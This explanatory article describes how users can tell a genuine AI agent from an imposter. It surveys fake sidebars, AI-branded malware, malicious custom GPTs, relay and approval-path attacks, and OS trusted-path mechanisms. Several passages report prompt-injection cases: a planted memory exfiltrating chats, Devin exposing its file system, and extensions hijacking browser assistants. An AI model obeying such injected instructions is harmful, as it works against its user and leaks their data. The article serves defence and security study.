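# How users can verify they are instructing the genuine AI agent and not an imposter

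## What does it mean to be instructing the genuine agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls the next tool until it has finished. In the paper's example, the user types one sentence asking the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file, and the agent works out the steps itself.

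Agents of this kind already handle money. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents buy things for users, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Those subscribers must authorise each purchase and complete a security check, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). They enter their card details only once, a convenience that Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) emphasises. After that, approving a purchase is nearly all they do to pay. Three weeks later Google opened Chrome's auto browse, which operates websites on the user's behalf, to a cheaper subscription tier in the United States and India, as McNeal reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026).

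The control channel is everything that an instruction, answer or approval passes through between the user and the agent. Verifying an agent means establishing that this channel ends at the agent the user has in mind and that nobody has altered what travels along it. In interface spoofing, an attacker imitates the look, sound or name of an interface so that the user deals with the attacker's version instead.

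### Authentication in two directions

Authentication is the process of proving an identity, and in computing it is mostly people who have had to prove theirs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines authentication as a person showing possession and control of something tied to their account, such as a password or a security key. Under this definition, the same exchange of messages may also show the person that they have reached the intended party, but it doesn't have to.

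Mutual authentication can hardly be optional with an agent. Cloudflare's *What is mutual authentication?* compares it to hailing a car through an app, where the passenger checks the licence plate and the driver asks for the passenger's name. Without it, a user may give instructions and secrets to an imposter, and an agent will take orders from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, an agent deleted its own memory files for someone who had only changed their display name to the owner's.

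An imposter that fools the user can often go on to fool the genuine agent. In phishing, as NIST describes it, an attacker lures a person to a counterfeit site and uses what they reveal there to masquerade as them at the real one. A fake agent that collects a user's login can likewise pose as that user to the genuine agent. Records may be little help afterwards, because an agent usually works inside sessions where the user has already logged in. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) points out that in such sessions the logs don't show whether the agent or the user took an action.

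When a browser opens a secure connection, it uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https", to check the server's certificate before it sends anything private. This authenticates the server to the browser, but no certificate authenticates what is on the screen to the person, who has to judge it by appearance.

Standards work on agents has so far focused on how systems authenticate them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can authorise what it does. They were drafting a NIST project on agents inside businesses, where an organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. A later round might cover agents that serve individuals.

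### The chain behind the word "genuine"

Calling an agent genuine makes several claims at once, and each of them can be false while the others are true:

1. The display: what the person sees or hears, whether a sidebar, a chat account or a voice.
2. The program: the app or extension that produces the display.
3. The connection: the network route from the program to the provider.
4. The service: the servers at the far end of that route.
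5. The model and its configuration: which model answers, and with what standing instructions, memory and tools.
6. The approval path: the route by which a request for permission reaches the person and the answer gets back.

Only the display is open to inspection. The person infers the rest.

Suppose a bookkeeper has an invoice for £1,840 from a roofing firm open in her browser and types "pay this invoice" into the assistant's sidebar. The assistant reads the firm's name, the amount and the account number off the page, goes to her bank, where she is already logged in, and fills in a transfer. A card then appears with the firm's name, the amount and an "Approve" button. She presses it, and the sidebar displays a message that the money has gone. Chrome's agent works in a similar way, requesting confirmation before it enters banking sites and again before it completes a payment, according to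 SecurityWeek.

An attacker could also replace the display. For *AI Sidebar Spoofing*, the browser security company SquareX built a malicious extension that imitated the sidebar of Perplexity's browser, Comet. The copy looked the same as the original, SC Media reports, and the extension could draw its replies from another language model following the attacker's instructions, so the conversation would be fluent too. When a user asked how to sell cryptocurrency, the fake sidebar returned convincing directions with a link to a counterfeit login page. A fake sidebar might politely ask the bookkeeper to log in to her bank again before the payment can proceed. Banks ask this often enough that she probably wouldn't be suspicious.

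A fake assistant doesn't need to imitate another program on the user's machine, because she has installed it under the right name and icon and it draws its own window. It can pass her request to the real service with a different account number in the transfer, while still showing her the original number.

The connection is the only link where she might get a warning. An attacker between the program and the provider who lacks a valid certificate will fail the TLS check, and a well-made program will refuse to continue. But she may get no warning if the program skips the check, or if malware has added the attacker's own certificate authority to the list her computer trusts.

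A false service can pass a certificate check with a valid certificate for its own address. If someone has changed a setting so that the program contacts a lookalike address, the certificate matches that address, and the encryption protects the user's conversation with the attacker. The attacker's server can then carry out a relay attack, forwarding everything to the genuine service and returning its answers with one account number changed. Because the user has logged in to the genuine service through the relay, even her past conversations appear as usual.

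Even when the servers belong to the right company, the model or its configuration may have changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text hidden in a document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the data. A planted memory on the bookkeeper's account could record that the roofing firm has changed banks, even though she is using the real sidebar. If a weaker model replaced the usual one, she might notice clumsier replies over a long task, but paying an invoice takes two or three lines of text, which gives her little to judge by.

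That leaves the approval path. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) defines twelve attacks on it, including decoy recipients and label spoofing. In the bookkeeper's case, the card could show the roofing firm and £1,840 while the actual transfer names another account, or other software on her computer could press the button before she has read the card.

In most of these cases she sees nothing different. An attacker who controls the display can copy whatever the genuine agent would have shown, and an attacker who interferes somewhere behind the display can leave it unchanged. She may first learn that something is wrong when the roofing firm sends her a payment reminder.

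She lacks a trusted path, a direct link between a person and the trusted part of a system. Other software can neither imitate nor intercept this link. Under NIST's *trusted path* definition, only the user or the system's own security functions can activate it.

### Imposters, compromised agents and substituted models

The bookkeeper's money can go astray through failures that need quite different remedies, and people often discuss them as if they were one.

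An imposter agent is a program or service that passes itself off as the agent the user means to instruct. A compromised agent is the genuine agent acting on an attacker's instructions. Model substitution occurs when a genuine service runs a different model from the one it names, perhaps to save money, so there may be no attacker. An identity check can expose an imposter, but a compromised agent will pass it because it is genuine. Training a model to resist manipulation helps against compromise, but not against an imposter such as a fake sidebar that uses a different model. Proof that a server belongs to the right company does not show which model the server is running.

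Most research has focused on compromise. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names indirect prompt injection as the primary new threat to browsers with agents. The attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer review, and the agent follows them. All eleven case studies that Christodorescu and colleagues collect involve genuine agents and tools. In one, the coding agent Devin visited a website containing a malicious prompt, started a web server that exposed its entire file system, and used one of its own tools to open that server to the internet. Devin could still have proved its identity to its user at any point during the attack.

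So good results against compromise carry over poorly to imposters. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, built a defence called INTACT, which gives the model one element of a web page at a time and confines each step to what that element could do anyway. In tests on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planner, each at most as a request for the user's consent, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. But Iqbal assumes that the user, the browser and the harness (the code around the model) are trustworthy. An imposter brings its own harness and has no reason to include INTACT. *SPIDES* (2026), another defence for browser agents, also excludes attacks on the browser or the website and deals only with injections aimed at the agent. These are reasonable limits for research, but they mean that a low attack success rate in such work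 is not evidence about fake sidebars.

One case doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Iqbal cites researchers who asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. The imposter was the shop, and the case is closest to compromise because the attacker's page steered a genuine agent. But delegating also weakened a safeguard. Browsers display a site's address on the assumption that a person will look at it, and here the purchase could go through without anyone looking.

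### How far each attacker can reach

Few attackers can replace every link, so the value of a defence depends on which attacker it has to stop. The list below ranks attackers from least to most control over the user's device. An attacker who relays messages on the network comes last because that position does not fit on this scale.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Links within reach in the invoice example | What stays out of reach |
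|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | The contents of its own tab | The display, inside that tab; the agent's behaviour, if the agent reads the page | The address bar and the rest of the browser's own controls; other programs |
| A browser extension or app | Pages on every site the user has given it permission for, or a window of its own | The display, the program, and approvals that appear inside a page or that window | Prompts from the operating system; usually, the insides of other programs |
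| Malware in the operating system | The whole screen, the keyboard, stored files and the list of trusted certificates | Everything on the device, including its end of the connection | The provider's servers; a separate device |
| Someone relaying messages on the network | Traffic between the user and the service | The connection, the apparent service, and approvals in transit | The device itself; connections whose two ends properly check each other |

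A web page is a weak position for an attacker but an easy one to get, because the attacker does not need to own the site. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) examines WebMCP, a standard that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. It considers attacks through a compromised advertising or analytics script on a legitimate site. The script has the same privileges as the site's own code and can register malicious tools for the agent to call.

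Browser extensions have different privileges from web pages, and SecurityWeek considers the extension version of sidebar spoofing more significant than the web page version because it works on any website. The extension needs only ordinary permissions, which SC Media lists as access to web pages and storage. SC Media also notes that it could be disguised as a password manager or an AI tool. People do install such tools. Microsoft found AI-assistant extensions collecting full web addresses and the text of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, with activity across more than 20,000 business customers' networks.

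Malware in the operating system can draw any screen and press any on-screen button. NIST's guidelines address part of this threat with "authentication intent", a deliberate action by the user, such as pressing a button, that makes it harder for malware to log them in without their knowledge. The press shows that someone was there and meant to log in, but not that the account number on their screen was correct.

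NIST assumes that an attacker on the network may eavesdrop, impersonate or hijack a session at any point between the two parties. Correct use of TLS stops most of this, unless the user has connected to the attacker in the first place. A fake web page, extension or app can cause this, so relays often use one as a front end. Relays are also hard to detect by asking questions. If the bookkeeper grows suspicious and asks the sidebar what she paid last month, she will get the right answer, because the relay gets it from the genuine agent.

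## How do imposters take the place of an AI agent?

Attackers can replace almost any part of the connection between a user and an agent, and criminals have already replaced several. Their attacks are mostly crude, often just ordinary malware under an AI company's name. Security researchers have built most of the more polished imposters, which hold a conversation and answer most questions properly.

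### A fake sidebar in a real browser

SquareX's copy of the Comet sidebar replaces only the display. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* explains that when the user opens a new tab, the malicious extension draws the fake panel by adding code to the page. The extension alters its language model's replies only when the user asks for certain kinds of instructions, so a user who tested it with a few everyday questions would find nothing wrong.

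The changes can be very small. In one of SquareX's demonstrations, a user asks how to install Homebrew, a Mac program that people install by pasting in a command. The sidebar gives the correct steps but alters that command so that it gives the attacker control of the computer. In another, the user asks for a file-sharing site, and the sidebar recommends one that the attacker runs. The user then approves a permission request that gives the attacker access to their whole Gmail and Google Drive without needing their password.

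An attacker can tamper with a legitimate extension instead of writing one. SquareX demonstrated the attack on Comet and on OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and found that it was also possible on Brave, Edge and Firefox.

OpenAI's safeguards prevent the Atlas agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other apps on the computer. But these limits apply to the genuine agent, and in this attack the user does the clicking and pasting. SquareX reported its findings to Perplexity and OpenAI, though SecurityWeek doubts that browser makers can fully fix a problem that depends so heavily on the victim's actions. SquareX sells protection against malicious extensions, and its evidence consists of staged scenarios, which show that the attack works but not that anyone has used it.

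An extension can also read or alter a user's prompt without drawing anything on the page. The prompt box is an ordinary part of the web page, so the extension needs only basic access to the page to do this. The security company LayerX calls this "Man in the Prompt", according to Hackread's *Browser Extensions Can Exploit ChatGPT, Gemini in ‘Man in the Prompt’ Attack*. If the extension alters the prompt, the user is still on the genuine page, but the genuine model answers a prompt they didn't write. For example, an extension could add a sentence about the account number to the bookkeeper's "pay this invoice" before it reaches her agent.

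### Extensions and apps under a borrowed name

Some imposters are programs that users choose to install. Microsoft analysed a browser extension called "Search for perplexity ai", which used Perplexity's branding and a web address similar to the company's own. After installation, it opened an ordinary-looking welcome page and made itself the browser's default search engine. Every character the user typed into the address bar then went to the operator's server. The browser continued to a real search engine, so the user saw normal results and the operator did not have to imitate Perplexity's answers.

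The operator had left the server's code inside the extension. That code logged every incoming request, which convinced Microsoft that the collection was intentional. Microsoft found no firm evidence of password theft and concluded that the operator mainly wanted search traffic and data about users. Google removed the extension after Microsoft reported it.

Sophos, a security company that monitors other businesses' computers, found four customers who had installed a fake Perplexity extension. It behaved in the same way and was probably the same extension. Its Chrome Web Store page showed 10,000 users and a rating of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews (Markovic, 2026, *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*). That rating would have reassured a user who checked it before installing the extension.

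Sophos also found an extension called "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude" that stole information and communicated with the attackers' servers. It is the closest real-world counterpart to SquareX's fake sidebar, but its name suggests it was presented as a new product, not as an assistant the user already had.

Fake desktop programs can do more damage because they run outside the browser. Many of the cases Sophos reviewed involved what it calls InstallFix, a polished installation guide that ends with a command for the user to copy and run. InstallFix is a variant of ClickFix, in which a page shows a false error or security check and gives a command to resolve it. An InstallFix page doesn't need a false error because visitors have come to install something and expect to follow steps. Developers are used to installing genuine tools such as Homebrew by copying and running a command.

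The imitation may be quite poor. Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* describes a fake Claude site with fonts and colours like the real one's but only a handful of links, most of which led back to the front page. The site spread a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer, that Sophos believed was previously undocumented. Trying the other links would have exposed the site, but someone who has come to download a program has little reason to do so.

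Rapid7 found a fake Claude installer at a few customers in the European Union and the United States, when few others in the security industry had noticed the campaign. In May 2026, the antivirus company Kaspersky uncovered fake Claude apps for Windows, macOS and Linux and linked them to Silver Fox, a hacking group known for long-running intrusions. The installers silently gave the attackers lasting access to the machine, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Detects 92,000+ Malware Attacks Disguised as AI Services* (2026).

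A fake installer doesn't have to work as an assistant. Once it has run, the attacker may be able to read the user's files and saved logins. An attacker with enough control of the system can also interfere with the genuine agent.

Attackers bring people to these programs through adverts, search results and email. An email campaign may also steal payment details directly, without using a program. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails from a sender displayed as "ChatGPT", which told recipients to update their payment method to keep their subscription. The links led to pages that collected card details, names and addresses. On 5 May 2026 Microsoft detected 4,500 of these emails, nearly all sent to South Africa, and on another day the wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 across South Africa, Switzerland and Austria. The attackers needed only a list of email addresses and a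 website. Some fake sites also draw a false browser window inside the page, with an address bar showing the genuine address.

### Imposters at the genuine address

Sophos advises people to install AI tools only from domains they have confirmed belong to the vendor. That would protect them from lookalike sites, but attackers have also placed lures on the vendors' own domains.

Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* collects several examples. In July 2026, Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for attacks, saw people search Bing for Claude's desktop app and arrive at a fake download page on Anthropic's real Claude site. An attacker had made the page as an artifact, a piece of content that any Claude user can create and publish. Its download link led to another site, which delivered malware.

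The campaign hit more than 29 organisations. Anthropic labels every public artifact "Content is user-generated and unverified" and, according to Huntress, does nothing else to vet their contents. Anthropic had removed the page by 22 July, after Huntress reported it. But the site that redirected people to the malware was outside Anthropic's control, and Huntress continued to see infections from it in August.

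Imposters can also use shared conversations, which users of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok can publish at public links on the provider's own site. In one case, someone searching Google for Claude on a Mac clicked a sponsored result and reached a shared Claude conversation made to look like an Apple Support guide. The instructions included pasting in a command, which installed software that stole passwords, browser cookies and the keys to cloud accounts.

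In an earlier case, in December 2025, attackers steered ChatGPT and Grok into giving harmful advice about freeing disk space on a Mac. They then published the conversations and raised their ranking in Google's results for that topic.

A shared link can also open a page that looks nothing like a conversation. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert on an Azerbaijani government website, describes links on ChatGPT's real site that opened a false notice. According to the notice, heavy traffic had made the web version unavailable, and users should download the desktop app to continue.

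The "Plus 5.6" case came closer to a fake agent. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers created a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with its own name and instructions and can share with others. They called it "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an official OpenAI model. Some victims searched Google for "chatgpt", clicked a sponsored result and arrived at a chat page with ChatGPT's real address in the browser.

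Whatever visitors typed, they got much the same reply, citing availability problems and linking to a "backup domain". The link opened a page imitating a security check by Cloudflare, a company many websites use to screen out bots. To pass, visitors had to copy and run a command. The command eventually installed a remote access trojan, malware that let the attackers watch the screen, search files and use the webcam and microphone.

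The page, the connection and the servers belonged to OpenAI. The attackers only configured the assistant, giving it a name and whatever instructions produced the false notice. The page's address was accurate, but it could not show who had configured the assistant.

OpenAI removed the custom GPT on 25 September after Huntress reported it. Two days later, the researchers found another from the same campaign. The second was still online on 29 September but no longer led to the fake security check, according to *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026). By then, Huntress had handled at least 40 incidents involving the fake security check's domain, but could confirm that only two had come through a custom GPT. On this evidence, the custom GPT was a minor route into a larger campaign.

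### Voice assistants and names that sound alike

Voice assistants had a similar problem with names several years earlier. Amazon lets other companies publish "skills", small apps that users open by saying the skill's name to Alexa. On a speaker without a screen, users have no address or logo to check, so they depend on Alexa to recognize the name correctly and choose the right skill.

In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella, Murley and colleagues ran 11,460 recordings of spoken English words through Alexa and found that it consistently misheard some words in the same way. An attacker could therefore publish a skill under the misheard name and receive users who had asked for a different skill. An attacker could also target particular groups of speakers, because some errors were more common among them.

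Zhang, Mi, Feng and colleagues extended the attack to Google's assistant in *Dangerous Skills* (2019). A user who asks for "Capital One", the bank, might get a malicious skill named "Capital Won". If the attacker has registered "Capital One please", a user who adds "please" to the request could also get the attacker's skill.

The same researchers described a second attack, voice masquerading, in which a malicious skill impersonates the assistant. When the user asks for a different skill, the malicious one can pretend to switch to it and then impersonate it. It can also say goodbye but keep listening. The attacker only needs to publish a skill that somebody opens, and could then capture whatever the user says, including account details.

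Amazon and Google acknowledged the findings. In June 2023, Google closed its platform for third-party conversational apps on Google Assistant. This removed the legitimate apps and also stopped imposters from using this route there.

### Taking over the genuine assistant

An attacker can take control of the real sidebar instead of making a fake one. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that a single browser extension could take control of the AI assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains how.

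All five products divide the assistant into two parts. A component inside the browser can read the screen and carry out actions, while the company's servers determine what it should do. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page that belongs to the company. Extensions can't command the component directly, but many have permission to change web pages. Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there, so they reached the component as if the company had issued them.

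The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. What it could then do depended on the powers that each company had given its assistant:

| What the extension could do | Gemini in Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files on the computer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
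| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Obtain the browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Forever Security considered Comet the worst case, because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given that agent broad powers.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the Chrome flaw to Google in October 2025. According to its account, Chrome by design lets extensions alter Gemini's web page in an ordinary tab, which gives them no special powers. But when the same page opened in Chrome's Gemini panel, the browser gave it access to files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. An extension that could alter the page there gained the same access.

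Unit 42 showed that after a user opened the real Gemini panel with the real Gemini button, an attacker could display a phishing page inside it. The attack required nothing of the user beyond that click. This is worse for the user than SquareX's fake sidebar, because the browser itself draws the frame around the attacker's content. The fake sidebar sits in a web page, where users might notice that it is in the wrong position or lacks a menu.

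The extension also deceives the agent. Except in Chrome, where Forever Security did not gain control of the agent, the component carried out an attacker's commands because they came from the right page. The page's address cannot show that the user wanted an action, so an agent that acts on such commands needs other evidence.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, in July. The Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings are not in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's own account. Forever Security says it received bounties of $7,000 for Comet, $900 for Opera Neon and $600 for Claude in Chrome, and companies rarely pay for reports they consider baseless.

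All five takeovers are demonstrations, and each works only if the malicious extension is already in the victim's browser. Unit 42 thinks people make too much of this requirement. It points to a growing number of malicious extensions in web stores, and to criminals who buy or hijack a legitimate extension and send a malicious update to everyone who has it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has an interest in this argument because it sells a browser meant to block such attacks, but the fake Perplexity extension supports the argument. That extension had permission to change network traffic, one of the two permissions used in the takeovers, although it asked for access only to its operator's own site.

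### How common is impersonation?

The most careful count, by Sophos, found fake software in 30 of 38 malicious incidents involving AI. Claude was the most common disguise, appearing in 26 cases. Sophos started with 86 cases from its monitoring service, dated July 2025 to June 2026, that staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34 of them as malicious activity involving AI and added four from other investigations.

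Thirty cases in a year is not many, but the figure covers only organisations that pay Sophos to monitor their computers. It excludes home users, who have nobody to investigate an infection for them. The review also ruled out more than half of the tagged cases on closer examination, so a rough count can greatly overstate the number of cases.

Kaspersky's figures are far larger. *Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the company found 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services in 2026. Antivirus companies usually count the times their software detects something malicious, and many of those detections are attacks it has just blocked. The figures are therefore a better guide to how often criminals try this disguise than to how many people they harm.

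Fake ChatGPT apps made up about 49% of the attacks in Kaspersky's data, and fake Claude and Gemini apps around 18% each, according to the news site radar.ph. Sophos found almost the reverse. The two companies have different customers, and a single busy campaign can account for most of a set of 38 incidents, so neither ranking is good evidence of which brand is riskier to use.

Kaspersky also counted more than 15,000 malware samples, but press accounts differ on what they imitated. Security MEA describes them as fake "agentic AI software", including copies of the agent OpenClaw, while radar.ph refers more broadly to AI software. Even if all the samples imitated AI agents, the number of separate fake agents could be much smaller, because each sample is one malicious file and criminals often produce many slightly different files from the same program to avoid detection.

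All these figures come from companies that sell protection, but not all of their conclusions are alarming. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes its findings as fairly good news, because existing defences deal with malware whatever it is called. In the impersonation cases it reviewed, the decisive protections responded to how the malware arrived and behaved, and none were specific to AI.

The figures cover malware and phishing that use an AI brand, but not cases where people gave instructions to a fake agent and believed its answers. A fake sidebar that changes one link in one reply may install nothing on the computer, so a service that looks for malware could easily miss it. The victim might report a stolen account without suspecting the sidebar. It is therefore hard to tell whether such attacks are rare or just unrecorded.

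Fake agents that answer questions convincingly may be rare for now, because a criminal who can persuade someone to paste in a command gets control of the whole computer within minutes and has little need to build one. That could change as more people let agents pay for things. A fake agent could then take money through a payment the user willingly approves, without any malware.

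## How can an operating system prove that a prompt is genuine?

Users of shared computers faced imposters long before AI agents existed. In login spoofing, someone writes a program that displays a copy of the login screen, starts it on a shared terminal and walks away. The next person types a username and password. The program saves them, reports a wrong password and closes, and the real login screen appears. The victim logs in on the second attempt and assumes the first failed because of a typing mistake.

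Criminals still use this trick, and they also imitate the password requests that interrupt people while they work. Y-Security's *T1056.002 GUI Input Capture* (2020), a copy of an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, gives examples. Cuckoo Stealer asked Mac users for their password in a window with the message "macOS needs to access System Settings", and the hacking group FIN4 displayed fake Windows login requests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says attackers may also watch what the user is doing and time the request to match.

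An operating system can do more to prove that a prompt is genuine than a website or chat service can. It controls the keyboard and the screen, so it can reserve a key or part of the screen for itself.

### The trusted path in the Orange Book

*Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the early 1970s. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a user who authorises passing on a permission needs a secure path to the program that carries it out. Their example is closer to approving an agent's payment than to logging in.

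The US Defense Department made the idea a requirement in its 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The book graded computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1. It defined a trusted path much as NIST does now, as a direct link between a person at a terminal and the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that enforces the system's security.

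At level B2, a system had to provide such a path for logging in, and only the user could start it. Level B3 extended the path to other times when the user needed to be certain of reaching the trusted computing base, such as when changing security level. The path also had to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

Both levels require the user to start the exchange. A prompt that appears unasked doesn't meet this requirement, even if it is genuine. The bookkeeper's approval card appeared unasked because the agent had reached a step that needed her permission, and most approval requests from agents work this way.

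### Secure attention keys

The usual way to open a trusted path is a secure attention key, a key or combination that only the operating system can receive. It works in four steps:

1. The user presses the combination before typing anything secret.
2. The kernel, the core of the operating system that deals directly with the hardware, receives the key press before any program can.
3. The system ends the programs that could be imitating a prompt, or switches to a screen that they can't reach.
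4. The system displays its own prompt, and whatever the user types goes only there.

When the user presses the keys, the real prompt replaces even a fake login screen that looks perfect, and the fake program can't detect the keypress.

Windows NT required Ctrl+Alt+Del before every login. The system captures this combination whatever else is running and switches to a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can neither draw nor read the keyboard. But as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out, Windows doesn't tell users to refuse their password to any window that appears without the key press. Legitimate programs regularly ask for the password in such windows, as Microsoft's own Outlook did. Later versions of Windows don't normally require the combination on home computers, so many people never formed the habit of pressing it.

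Windows also uses a separate desktop, called the secure desktop, for User Account Control (UAC), the prompt that asks permission before a program makes changes to the system. The rest of the screen dims, and other programs can't press the "Yes" button. But the user doesn't summon this prompt and can judge it only by its appearance, so a program that fills the screen can imitate it by drawing a dimmed desktop with a false prompt in the middle.

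A false prompt that asks for a password gives the attacker the password, but one that asks only for a "Yes" gives the attacker nothing, because Windows never receives the click and grants no permission. A system that needs only a click from the user is therefore safer against imitation than one that needs a secret, provided that no other software can produce the click.

Linux has taken a harsher approach. *Linux 2.4.2 Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001) describes a key that kills every program that could be posing as a login screen. Morton calls the method undefeatable, but adds that someone has to teach users to press the key before they log in. The kernel's documentation still includes his text, now titled *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*.

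Lennart Poettering created systemd, which starts and manages most Linux systems. He thinks the kernel's key is fairly easy to get around. Pressing the key kills the programs that have the console open, but an attacker with access to the console can reopen it immediately. If the system's first process is writing a status message at the time, the key can kill that process too, which stops the whole machine.

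His alternative arrived with systemd version 257 in December 2024 (*systemd 257 released*, 2024). A system service called logind watches for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever user's session is on the screen. When it detects the combination, it sends a signal to the display manager, the program that draws the login screen, which should then switch back to that screen. This doesn't kill any processes, and it works against a web page that has filled the screen with a false login. But if the display manager doesn't respond to the signal, the false login stays on the screen.

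### Labels that programs can't draw

An attention key gives proof at one moment, but an operating system can also mark every window continuously to show which program it belongs to. EROS, an experimental operating system, dims all windows except the one in use and labels them clearly. Nitpicker, a similar window system, does the same.

Qubes OS, which people can install on an ordinary PC, uses coloured borders to show where each window comes from. The user divides their work between isolated virtual machines, perhaps one for banking and another for casual browsing, and gives each a colour. A trusted part of the system draws a border in that colour around each of the machine's windows. If the browsing machine is red, a malicious page there can copy the bank's window exactly, but it can't draw outside its own red border.

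Bravo-Lillo and colleagues doubt that dimming is an effective signal, and note that an attacker who can imitate an entire window can also imitate its label. The coloured border partly answers this objection, because the copied window still sits inside a real border of the wrong colour. The user still has to notice the border's colour and remember what it means.

The border would not help users spot a fake sidebar, because the real assistant and the malicious extension both run inside the same browser and would have the same colour. Such labels distinguish one compartment from another, but an agent that works in the browser shares its compartment with the web pages and extensions most likely to imitate it.

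### Confirmation on a phone's own hardware

Everything so far assumes that the operating system is intact. Some phones can confirm an action even when it isn't, by giving a small piece of trusted hardware its own connection to the user.

Since the iPhone X, iPhones have had a physical connection from the side button to the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one. Apple calls this "secure intent". When the owner double-presses the button to pay with Apple Pay, the Secure Enclave detects the press directly, so even malware in the kernel can't fake it. But like the button presses in NIST's guidelines, the double-press doesn't prove what the screen was showing.

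Android Protected Confirmation also covers the words on the screen. On supported phones, an app can ask the user to approve a short statement, which could include an amount and an account number. If the user approves, the app can sign the statement with a key stored on the phone. According to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, an approval shows with high confidence that the user saw the text, even if an attacker controls the kernel.

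Before the first payment, the app creates a signing key reserved for confirmations and sends the public half to the bank, with certificates that let the bank check where the key came from. For each payment, the bank sends a random number that it will accept only once, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval. The phone displays the statement, the user approves it, and the app signs the statement and the number together. The bank checks the signature, the number and the wording before it moves any money.

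Android Developers insist that the wording be checked, since the text is the only part the user has approved. Suppose malware asks the bookkeeper to confirm £18 but sends her bank an order for £1,840. The signature will be valid, but the amounts won't match. If the malware instead puts £1,840 and the wrong account number in the statement, the trusted display will show both accurately, and she will have to catch the error herself.

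Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the feature doesn't keep the statement secret, so apps shouldn't use it to show private information. The feature may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which could exclude people who rely on a screen reader.

The future of Android Protected Confirmation is unclear. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change preserved in the code of an Android variant, declared the feature obsolete. Phone makers had to write and maintain a lot of display code for each device's secure hardware and couldn't share it, and few app developers had used the feature. Even so, according to the change, the more common alternatives are less secure.

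OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* later reversed this as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's reference page had no deprecation notice when it was last updated in February 2026. So the feature is still documented, but an app can't assume that a customer's phone supports it.

The table sets out what each mechanism depends on and where it stops working.

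| Mechanism | What it must assume | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+Alt+Del | An intact Windows kernel; a user who presses the keys first | Web pages and ordinary programs that imitate the login screen | Any password request that the user answers without pressing the keys |
| Windows secure desktop | Intact Windows system software | Programs that try to press "Yes" for the user | A full-screen copy that asks for a password |
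| Linux kernel key | An intact kernel; an attacker who can't reopen the console | Programs posing as the login screen | Login screens that users trust without pressing the key |
| systemd key | Intact system services; a display manager that responds | Full-screen copies of the login screen | The same lapse by the user |
| Coloured borders | Intact display software; separate compartments; a user who checks the colour | A program posing as one from another compartment | Imitation within one compartment |
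| Apple's secure intent | Intact button wiring and Secure Enclave | Malware that simulates a button press, even from the kernel | A misleading screen |
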